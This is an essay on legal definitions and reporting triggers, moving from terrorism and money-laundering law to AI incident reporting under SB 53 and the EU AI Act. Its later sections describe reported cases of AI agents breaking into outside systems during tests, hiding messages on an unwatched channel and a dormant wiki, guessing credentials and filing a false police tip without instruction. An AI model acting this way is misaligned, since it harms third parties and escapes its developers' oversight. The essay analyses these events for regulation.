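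In the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev and his brother used pressure cookers packed with explosive powder and pieces of metal. US criminal law classes such a bomb as a destructive device, and therefore as a weapon of mass destruction. Prosecutors also had to show a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which was easy because the marathon was an international race through a business district. They did not have to prove a political motive or a minimum number of deaths. A jury convicted Tsarnaev on all 30 counts in April 2015, and he received a death sentence. The government never certified the bombing as terrorism for insurance purposes, even though criminal law treated it as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

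The definition depends on the type of device and not on the harm it does, so the "mass" in the offence's name is misleading. The offence covers threats, attempts and conspiracies, so it can apply even if nobody is hurt. In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Harroun, a former American soldier, with conspiring to use a rocket-propelled grenade in Syria's civil war. He later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and was released after about six months in custody. The gunman who killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017 used ordinary rifles, which fall outside the definition because they are not destructive devices.

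Boston prosecutors needed an offence that covered bombs, and the federal definition of "weapon of mass destruction" worked well for them, but it causes problems when the term is used for another purpose. Under the procedure that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI incidents, cases where an AI helps with a weapon of mass destruction go straight to other authorities. If a legislature adopted that rule with the federal definition, it would cover a chatbot's advice on a pipe bomb, which the ordinary meaning probably would not.

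American judges have sometimes narrowed a broad statutory definition to the ordinary meaning of the term. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was expecting a child by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treats almost any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the user has a peaceful purpose. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction. Most of the justices reasoned that nobody would ordinarily call this a chemical weapon, and that Congress would have been clearer if it had meant to take over such local crimes. Justice Scalia objected that the text plainly covered her and that the majority had rewritten it. His objection is fair, but the result fits the purpose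 of a treaty against chemical warfare much better than upholding the conviction would have.

### Resolutions 1373 and 1566

UN Security Council resolution 1373 of 28 September 2001 ordered states to punish terrorism but did not define it, so a government could comply with almost any definition. States had 90 days to report on what they had done.

Martin Scheinin, the first UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, warned in 2005 that pressure to act against terrorism without an agreed definition could lead to abuses, some of them deliberate. After visiting Turkey in 2006, he criticised a law that defined terrorism mainly by its aims rather than by particular violent acts. Ben Emmerson, a later rapporteur, criticised the breadth of Saudi Arabia's 2014 law, which counted acts meant to disturb public order or harm the state's reputation as terrorism. Both laws used functional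 definitions that depended almost entirely on purpose, so they could cover peaceful critics.

In 2019 Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then rapporteur, reported that about two-thirds of the relevant letters her office had sent to governments since 2005 concerned measures against civil society. This shows that the misuse was not limited to a few isolated cases. It is not an estimate of the share of counter-terrorism cases that are abusive, because people write to the rapporteur when they have a complaint.

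The Security Council offered a narrower description in resolution 1566, adopted in October 2004, a month after terrorists seized a school in Beslan, Russia. It has three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

1. The attacker intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages.
2. The purpose is to spread terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting.
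3. The act is already an offence under one of the counter-terrorism treaties.

Under the Terrorist Financing Convention, either a treaty offence or the general test is enough, but resolution 1566 requires both. This requirement prevents a government from calling its critics terrorists, but it also excludes any act that the sectoral treaties do not cover. Scheinin's 2010 model definition keeps the resolution's first two conditions in similar form, specifying violence against members of the general population, and accepts a serious crime under national law in place of a treaty offence.

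| Event | Terrorism Act 2000 | Resolution 1566 | Scheinin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents bomb a patrol in Iraq | Yes | Disputed, because the bombing treaty leaves armed forces at war to the law of war | Probably not, because soldiers are the target |
| Miranda carries leaked files | Only with intent to endanger life or recklessness | No | No |
| Activists wreck an arms factory | Yes, if the damage is serious | No, unless they mean to kill or seriously injure | No, unless they mean to kill or seriously injure |
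| Southport, 2024 | No, because nobody proved a cause | No, because no treaty covers such stabbings | Only with proof of a purpose such as spreading terror |
| Christchurch mosques, 2019 | Yes | Probably not, because no treaty covers ordinary shootings | Yes |
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Read literally, resolution 1566 does not cover the murder of 51 people at prayer, which almost everyone regards as terrorism. Scheinin's version covers it but excludes leaked files and most damage to property, so of the three it probably comes closest to the ordinary meaning. However, it would not cover an attack that shut down a national payment system without endangering anybody. A legislature worried about such attacks would have to add them to the definition.

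### Deliberate breadth and its safeguards

Defenders of section 1 can argue that it has lasted well. In March 2017 a man drove a car into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge in London and then stabbed a police officer to death. No treaty on hijacking or bombing fits such an attack, but section 1 covered it without amendment. Its clause on electronic systems dates from 2000, long before most legislators thought much about hacking. These are advantages over the sectoral treaties, some of which took years to cover a new method of attack.

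The defence of such broad wording also relies on prosecutors, reviewers, Parliament and the courts to keep it within its purpose, which they have only partly done. Prosecutors give their consent after the police have used their powers, and the police did not need it to hold Miranda for nine hours at Heathrow. Most of the people arrested over Palestine Action by June had not yet been charged, so their cases had not needed a prosecutor's consent. Reviewers can only advise, and ministers have accepted advice to widen the definition more readily than advice to narrow it. Parliament voted on the Palestine Action ban, but the same order banned two other organisations, and members could not reject one ban without rejecting all three.

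Courts can provide a remedy, but they are slow. Miranda waited 29 months for the ruling that narrowed the definition. The ban on Palestine Action had been in force for 16 months when the Supreme Court heard the appeal. Judges also tend to defer to ministers on national security, as the Court of Appeal did in June. Green argues in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that broad ministerial powers now accompany an already broad law. If so, both the definition and its main safeguard have become weaker limits.

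Much of the difficulty comes from using one definition for very different purposes. Greene (2017) argues in *Defining Terrorism* that a single definition will always be broad because it has to suit every power that depends on it. In *What would a good definition of 'terrorism' look like?*, written for Liberty, Tecca (2026) similarly criticises a "one-size-fits-all" test that governs hundreds of powers and offences. An officer deciding whether to question a traveller needs a wide definition because the facts are still unclear, while a judge deciding whether to add years to a sentence has the facts and can apply a narrow one.

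A broad definition of an AI incident would do less damage than a broad definition of terrorism if it only triggered a report, since a needless report wastes staff time but doesn't deprive anyone of liberty. However, legislators may later use the same definition to decide when a company must pay a fine or withdraw a model, and wording that was acceptable for a reporting duty may be far too broad for that purpose.

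## What counter-terrorism reporting rules produced

American banks must report every cash transaction above a fixed amount and any transaction they have reason to find suspicious. Congress began this system in 1970 to combat money laundering and tax evasion, and extended it to terrorist financing after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Banks send both kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. The results allow an unusually direct comparison between a numerical threshold and a test that depends on judgement.

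### A fixed amount and a suspicion

A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. It files a suspicious activity report when it "suspects or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves money from illegal activity, is meant to evade the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. The figures below come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

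| | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in fiscal 2022 | 20.6 million | 4.3 million |
| Filed in fiscal 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Share of the tax investigators' report-led cases, fiscal 2025 | 9.2% | 89.3% |

The last row covers criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, that began with a report from a bank or another business. A suspicious activity report was about 43 times as likely as a currency report to start a case. This is a rough figure for one agency, and some of the cases may have started from older reports.

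Investigators mostly use currency reports to look people up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) estimates that 91% of these agencies find the reports important to their work, but that 64% could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

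Agencies open few of the currency reports. Banks and other businesses filed 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and by the end of 2023 agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Several large agencies also keep copies on their own systems. When GAO included most of those systems, it found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. These figures measure use imperfectly, since an agent can open a report without reading it, or read its main details in a list of search results without opening it.

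The fixed $10,000 limit also produces some of the best evidence for the test based on judgement, an effect these figures don't capture. Criminals who know about the limit split their cash into smaller deposits, which is itself a crime and a reason for a suspicious activity report. Banks recorded more than 900,000 cases of apparent splitting in each year from 2019 to 2023.

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO concluded in *Money Laundering* (1994) that the number of reports could fall substantially without harming law enforcement. Thirty years later it recommended much the same thing, and calculated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%, and an inflation-adjusted one by at least 90%.

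Investigators have good reason to object to a higher threshold. According to the IRS, the median amounts on the currency reports used in its criminal investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543. A $20,000 threshold would have eliminated more than half of those reports. Most reports just above $10,000 are unnecessary, but investigators can't tell from the amount alone which ones are needed.

A threshold is at least easy to change if somebody has the authority and the will. A FinCEN order of September 2026 requires currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*). Such orders last up to 180 days, and FinCEN can renew them. Raising the national threshold has been much slower. Members of Congress asked for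 a higher figure in July (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*), and in September the Treasury Secretary said the government was moving towards looser reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*).

Even the fixed $10,000 rule requires some interpretation. Banks must add up the cash transactions that one person makes in a day, including those made on someone else's behalf, but they disagree about what they have to do to comply. Some told GAO that they identify the person at the counter for every cash transaction, one starts at $500, and others wait until the amount passes $10,000.

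### Defensive filing

A bank may face a large fine for failing to report a criminal but normally faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. For example, if a report cost a bank $50 and the fine for missing a launderer were $100,000, the bank would save money by reporting any customer whose chance of being a launderer was above one in 2,000. If the fine rose to $1 million, that threshold would fall to one in 20,000.

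Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models how heavy fines lead banks to file so many reports that the authorities learn less from them. In the extreme case, a bank reports everybody, and its reports no longer help the authorities decide whom to investigate. Any vague reporting trigger risks such "defensive filing" if the penalty applies only to failing to report.

The evidence for this is mixed. European countries and the United States moved from fixed rules to reporting based on a bank's own assessment of risk, partly to reduce needless reports. In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, Unger and van Waarden (2009) found that the number of reports rose and their quality fell in most countries, while the opposite happened in the Netherlands. They attribute the difference to legal institutions and culture. This suggests that how authorities enforce a test matters as much as its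 wording.

The Netherlands later had the opposite problem with a list. Businesses had to report all transactions involving countries on an EU money-laundering blacklist, whether or not anything looked wrong. Couvée reports in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* that this rule produced roughly 358,000 reports in a year, fewer than 1% of which contained potential evidence of crime. The receiving office could not analyse them all, and the government wanted to scrap the rule. A precise item can be as over-inclusive as a vague test if it describes something that usually happens for innocent reasons.

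Stricter supervision doesn't always make reports worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can check whether a bank has investigated a suspicion properly, whereas fines for missed cases mainly encourage banks to file more reports.

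Banks also file currency reports defensively, although the trigger for these reports involves little judgement. American banks may exempt some low-risk business customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do so because claiming an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. As a result, FinCEN receives millions of reports about food shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators open these reports less often than other currency reports.

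In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules that would give more weight to whether a bank's controls are effective overall. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. If inspectors apply the rules with that in mind, banks will have less reason to file reports just in case.

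It is hard to tell how useful either kind of report is against terrorism. The FBI told FinCEN that 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations had links to such reports in fiscal 2025, compared with 47.6% of its investigations into organised drug crime. Subjects of those terrorism investigations appeared in 636 suspicious activity reports, about one in every 7,500 filed. But a single report may matter a great deal, and agencies rarely track what each one leads to. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) relays an earlier GAO finding that FinCEN gets limited data from law enforcement on how agencies use the reports.

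Even a perfectly worded reporting trigger can't produce a report if the reporter sees only ordinary behaviour. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found that no financial institution had filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks, and that nothing in the hijackers' transactions should have prompted one.

### Police reports and the Functional Standard

Police officers see different evidence, such as somebody filming the guards at a power station. After 2001 the federal government wanted local police to pass such observations on, and in January 2008 it issued a common definition, the *Functional Standard* for suspicious activity reporting. The first version covered behaviour that "may be indicative of" planning for terrorism or other crime. That wording could cover almost any behaviour, and civil liberties groups objected. The second version, issued in May 2009,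 covered only behaviour "reasonably indicative" of such planning.

The standard combines this general test with a list of 16 kinds of behaviour. Some are crimes or close to crimes, such as sabotage, theft of uniforms or passes, and attempts to break into a protected site. Others are usually innocent, such as taking photographs, asking questions about a building or buying unusual quantities of materials. An analyst first compares an officer's report with the list and then judges, from the circumstances, whether the behaviour is reasonably indicative of planning connected with terrorism. Only a report that passes both steps should enter the national system.

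The list therefore narrows what an analyst considers, and the general test is supposed to remove innocent matches. For photography and similar behaviour, the 2009 version added that officers need specific facts suggesting the behaviour is not innocent. A February 2015 version explained "reasonably indicative" as a concern that a reasonable observer could put into words. This is a lower standard than "reasonable suspicion", which a separate federal regulation requires for storing information about people in many shared criminal intelligence databases.

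The gap between the two standards led to *Gill v. Department of Justice*. In 2014 five Californians sued because they believed police had reported them for lawful behaviour. Khaled Ibrahim had tried to buy computers in bulk for his employer. Officers who searched Wiley Gill's home saw a web page about video games, and their report said he had a flight simulator game. Gill is a convert to Islam, and the plaintiffs argued that such a loose test encourages officers to act on religion or ethnic origin.

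They asked the courts to set the standard aside because the government had adopted it without public comment and had not used the stricter test of reasonable suspicion. The government won in the trial court in 2017 and on appeal in January 2019. The appeal judges held that the standard leaves analysts enough discretion not to count as a binding rule, so it did not need public consultation. They also accepted that the government could use a lower test for tips than for intelligence files. The decision left the test as loose as before, though it is sensible as administrative law, since a tip that already met the higher test would hardly need checking.

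### The Senate review of fusion centres

State and local fusion centres are offices where police and federal officials pool information about threats. In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a review of all 610 draft intelligence reports that Department of Homeland Security staff wrote at these centres from 1 April 2009 to 30 April 2010.

| Stage | Reports |
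|---|---|
| Drafted | 610 |
| Cancelled by the department before publication | 188 |
| Published, unclassified | 386 |
| Published, classified | 36 |
| Unclassified reports with some connection to terrorism | 94 |
| Of those 94, apparently duplicating a faster FBI process | 27 |

Nearly a third of the drafts never left the department, and only about a quarter of the published unclassified reports related to terrorism. One cancelled draft described a motorcycle club's leaflet that advised members to be polite to the police. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot.

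The numbers do not measure the *Functional Standard* directly, because they come from intelligence reports written by federal staff, not the suspicious activity reports that police submit. The system for sharing those police reports was still new. Fusion centres also deal with drugs, gangs and other crime, so a report unrelated to terrorism was not necessarily useless. Defenders of the centres complained that the review was out of date and left out other help the centres had given.

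Still, the cancelled drafts are strong evidence about the effects of broad triggers. Reviewers at headquarters had to read and reject 188 reports that colleagues with some training had thought worth writing. The subcommittee also found that the department had judged staff partly by how many reports they produced. Better-worded triggers would have done little to counteract that incentive.

### Counting the same attacks twice

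A change in definition can also make old and new figures impossible to compare. In April 2005 the US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) counted 651 significant terrorist attacks in 2004, with 1,907 deaths. The count included only attacks that involved the citizens or territory of more than one country, as the law on international terrorism required, and that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage.

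The nationality condition produced strange results. On 24 August 2004 suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners within minutes of each other. Only the one with a foreign citizen on board counted as international. In July 2005 the NCTC published a second count for 2004 that covered politically motivated violence by non-state groups against noncombatants, whatever their nationality.

| Year | What the NCTC counted | Attacks |
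|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Significant international attacks | 651 |
| 2004 | Attacks on noncombatants, domestic ones included | 3,192 |
| 2005 | Attacks on noncombatants, with a fuller search | 11,111 |

The wider definition raised the 2004 total almost fivefold, though the attacks themselves had not changed. The total for 2005 was higher still, partly because of the war in Iraq and partly because analysts had searched more thoroughly. The attacks counted that year killed about 14,600 people. The NCTC warned against comparing the 2005 total with 2004. Anyone who compared the first official figures for the two years would have concluded that terrorism had increased 17-fold.

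The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile, handles disputed cases in a way that would have avoided much of this. Every event in it must be an intentional act of violence, or threat of violence, by someone other than a state. It must also meet at least two of three criteria:

1. The act pursues a political, economic, religious or social goal.
2. There is evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims.
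3. The act falls outside legitimate warfare, particularly because it targets noncombatants.

The researchers record the answer to each criterion separately. An insurgent's bomb that hits an army patrol meets the first two criteria but not the third, so it enters the database, and anyone who considers such attacks warfare can filter it out. In another field, used systematically for events after 1997, they note any doubt about whether an event was terrorism and what else it might have been, such as guerrilla warfare or ordinary crime.

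This method lets people with different definitions use the same records, though it doesn't settle who is right about the patrol. The old records also remain useful under a new definition, as long as its criteria are among those already coded. Someone still has to judge what an attacker wanted, and the quality of the database depends on press reports that may be wrong or missing.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

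AI reporting definitions are more like these rules than like terrorism offences. Under SB 53, a developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but having the incident does not itself violate the reporting duty. This makes it practical to code criteria separately, because an authority can accept a report first and classify the event later.

Motive is also less of a problem in AI incident reporting. An officer who sees a stranger photographing a power station has to guess what the stranger plans to do, but a developer can report an agent's actions without knowing the reason for them. Where a definition excludes instructed actions, as the American guidance on control incidents does, the report form could accept "unknown" as an answer to whether the agent was instructed. Otherwise a developer might delay its report until an investigation had ruled out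 an outside attacker.

About 335,000 financial institutions and other businesses are registered to file with FinCEN, while only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. If ten developers each filed 60 reports a year and an analyst needed two hours per report, reviewing all 600 would take 1,200 hours, less than a year's work for one person. At the same pace, reviewing last year's suspicious activity reports would take 9.6 million hours.

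The experience of banks and fusion centres is therefore weak evidence that a broad AI trigger would overwhelm an authority with reports. The evidence would be stronger if the trigger covered every blocked connection or refused request, because software can generate thousands of these in a day. Each reporter's mistakes also matter more when there are few reporters. Several banks may notice the same launderer, so one can make up for another's mistake, but if one of ten developers misreads the law, the authority may miss everything that company would have reported.

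Bank reports and AI incident reports differ most in their subject. A bank usually reports a customer, and American law protects it from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. An AI developer reports its own product, so it has much more reason than a bank to interpret a vague trigger narrowly, and underreporting may turn out to be a greater danger in AI than defensive filing.

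The threat of heavy fines does not make every bank report too much, and a bank may stay silent when it is partly to blame. In October 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion after finding that it had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions on time. Prosecutors said that some of the bank's employees had helped launderers.

A fine for failing to report an incident works only if a company expects to be caught. If a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million costs it $100,000 on average. It would save money by concealing any incident that would cost more than that to disclose. A higher fine would make concealment less attractive, as would inspections, protection for employees who report incidents, and a rule that a report does not count as an admission of fault.

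A rule's wording can also make missing reports easier to find. A bank examiner can find missing currency reports by comparing the bank's cash records with the reports it filed. An inspector could do the same with a developer's logs if the law required a report whenever an agent entered an outside system without permission. A missing report would be much harder to prove if the law required one only when the developer considered the event serious.

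## How the definitions handled the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Two reporting laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, already applied to OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said that SB 53 did not require a report. OpenAI did report the breach to the European Union, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to.

### SB 53's four limbs

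SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any one of four kinds of event. The wording of the definition suggests how California officials could conclude that the breach fell below the threshold.

| Limb | What it covers | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | The agents took code and data, not a frontier model's weights, and hurt nobody |
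| 2 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The agents acted by a listed route, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| 3 | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| 4 | A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

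Gomez and colleagues describe the first limb as also covering property damage. Even with that wording, the limb would not cover the breach, because it concerns only a frontier model's weights.

The fourth limb is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it comes closest to covering the breach. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents turned an internal system for distributing software into an unauthorised message board. This was probably deception if they disguised their messages to escape notice, but probably not if they merely used a channel that nobody was watching.

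The limb's other conditions would be easier to meet. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. The limb also requires increased risk, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" about agents that can bypass safeguards and act dangerously on their own. It could still argue that an intrusion that hurt nobody is weak evidence of danger to more than 50 people. The officials' answer is therefore defensible, but it depends heavily on the word "deceptive". If the limb covered any technique for getting past a developer's controls, the breach would probably have been reportable.

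The parts of the definition that require harm also give odd results. An agent that escapes and causes one sprained wrist meets the third part, which sets no minimum number or severity of injuries, but one that escapes and destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting or deceiving anyone meets none of the four parts.

SB 53's faster duty for emergencies does not fill the gap. The statute's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 24 hours to disclose a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The duty therefore covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an agent took over a hospital's systems but had not yet hurt a patient, most people would call it an emergency, but the 24-hour duty would not apply unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

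Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have written to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the reporting form is for critical safety incidents, filers are asked to explain why the event qualifies, and the office is required to review only developers' reports. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If developers report only what the law requires, the first summary could include almost no incidents, despite a year of widely publicised break-ins.

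### The broader triggers that legislators gave up

Senator Wiener believes that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, and he has a good case on reporting. The bill would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of several ways, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls. The breach fits both descriptions. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach demonstrably increased that risk, but the duty to report would not have depended on an injury or on deception.

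New York's RAISE Act had a very similar trigger when legislators passed it in June 2025, before they rewrote the law in California's language. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but they use essentially the same definition as California, which no breakout so far has clearly met. A shared definition spares companies from applying three different tests, but it also means that the three states are likely to miss the same events.

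Newsom had promoted SB 53 as cutting-edge, according to Pho. After the breach he ordered new safety plans, and his expert panel has since proposed wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline. The deadline alone would not have sped up disclosure in July, because OpenAI identified its part on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. It could matter more in cases like the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal by one of OpenAI's agents. Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then e-mailed a general public inbox. But a shorter deadline applies only to events the definition covers, and the portal breach would probably fail SB 53's test for the same reasons as the Hugging Face breach.

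### Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report

European Commission officials say in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) that both companies told them about their incidents before the public heard. This doesn't prove that the law required the companies to report. Fischer and Presta conclude that the breach arguably led to none of the results listed in Article 3(49).

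The clause on fundamental rights is the least certain of these. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the clause does not require the infringement to be serious. If the agents accessed personal information about Europeans, a lawyer could argue that this alone made the breach reportable. On that reading, many minor data leaks involving AI would also be "serious incidents".

The Code of Practice offers a firmer basis. Its safety and security chapter gives developers five days to report when their model's involvement leads to a "serious cybersecurity breach", expressly including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likewise counts major cybersecurity breaches among the Code's serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the Code and learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so its deadline under that clause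 would have been 25 July.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Much depends on the Code's cybersecurity clause, because Article 3(49) has no equivalent. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that it owed no report if agents it built carried out an identical break-in.

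A company that has signed might also have no duty to report if the facts were different. If an agent escaped its test environment and spent a week on the internet without entering anybody's systems, nobody outside the company would have suffered a breach. If an agent asked an employee for the same files that OpenAI's agents obtained, and received them, that might be a cybersecurity breach in a broad sense, but a developer could reasonably doubt it. Even a clear intrusion must be "serious" to be reportable. The Commission's draft guidance offers limited help because it concerns high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template but that the criteria remain partly unspecified.

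Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applied to OpenAI's test at all. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. An accidental escape does not clearly count as real-world testing, because the term suggests a planned trial. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, calls the Act "product legislation" built around the moment a product enters the market.

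The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Its spokesman says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. This reading fits the purpose of the rules, since a break-in harms a company whether or not the model involved was on sale. But the exclusion itself doesn't mention effects on the internal market, and a court might decline to add that condition.

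This dispute could matter less if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market in July. Avcioglu reports that an internal research model carried out most of the breach, but that Sol also took part. In that case, OpenAI could not easily claim that the whole test came before any market release.

The dispute may soon get an official answer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during evaluation. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. These requests are not findings that either company broke the law.

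OpenAI's handling of two smaller incidents shows how much the definition leaves open to interpretation. Independent researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had performed harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had filed no formal report. In the other incident, agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv says that OpenAI did not report this either, but Hennis says that the Commission confirmed a report in early September. If Hennis is right, OpenAI reported the wiki incident, which looks further from the Act's definition, but not the RubyGems incident, which may have involved an attempted attack.

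### Six events under four definitions

The next table applies four definitions to six events. The answers are an independent reading of each text, not rulings by any authority. Anthropic disclosed two of the events (some visa applications and a false tip to the police) in October 2026. The answers for these two assume that an agent contacted a real authority without being instructed to and that nobody was hurt.

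| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | US control incident | OpenAI's proposed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, 2026 | No, though limb 4 is arguable | Disputed, but yes under the Code | Yes | Yes |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test, 2026 | No | Disputed, but probably yes under the Code | Probably | Yes, if confidential information was at risk |
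| OpenAI's agents use the German wiki, 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Yes, if significant | No |
| False police tip | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
| A state-backed group uses Claude for espionage, 2025 | No | Probably, under the Code | No | No |

The word "uninstructed" makes it unclear whether the Gemini case meets the American definition. Soares writes that the model found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the evaluation. Its testers had asked it to break into systems, so in one sense it followed instructions. But nobody had told it to break into those three companies, and the definition also covers breaches of implicit limits. The event probably counts, because a rule against attacking strangers is about as clear an implicit limit as a test could have.

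The wiki could fall under the fourth part of SB 53's definition if the agents used it to hide their messages from OpenAI and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is hard to show such a risk from chatter on an abandoned website. Hennis finds the wiki hard to fit into Article 3(49) as well. OpenAI's wording excludes the wiki because the agents do not appear to have bypassed anyone's security controls or exposed anyone's secrets.

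OpenAI's wording excludes the visa applications and the police tip because both went through channels open to the public and involved no break-in. Under the EU Act, a false tip could infringe somebody's rights if it named a real person and the police acted on it, as could an application that used a real person's details without permission. The American definition requires the action to be "significant", which a false accusation surely is but a single unwanted visa application may not be. If a user had asked for either one, it would be misuse and the American definition would exclude it.

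The espionage campaign is the only clear case of misuse in the table. Gomez and colleagues describe a Chinese-linked group that used Claude to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries until Anthropic detected and disrupted it. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the campaign would not have qualified anyway, because nobody reported injuries or damage on the scale the law requires. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but people still chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the actions were not uninstructed. OpenAI's wording excludes the campaign because customers already had access to the model. The Act itself covers serious disruption of infrastructure, which spying does not cause, so the Code's reference to cyberattacks is the best ground for a report.

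SB 53 requires a report of at most one of the six incidents, and possibly none. That is too few, because its legislators wanted warnings as well as reports of disasters, which is why they included the fourth part of the definition. The American definition covers most of the events that no person directed because its criteria concern conduct.

### A test on ten documented incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on real incidents, measured against the state of regulation in April 2026. Their procedure decides whether other countries need to know about an incident. It starts where a company's decision to report leaves off, but it has to answer many of the same questions. An assessor works through eight criteria:

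1. AI was a cause, with a stated level of confidence.
2. No existing law excludes the field, such as military use.
3. The event involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, leaked weights or a developer's loss of control, any of which sends it straight to other authorities.
4. The event shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case the assessor judges them together.
5. The harm is of a recognised kind and reaches level 4 or 5 on the severity scale.
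6. Containing it requires several countries to work together.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It is a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere.

The result is to escalate the incident, to send other countries an alert, or to discard it.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
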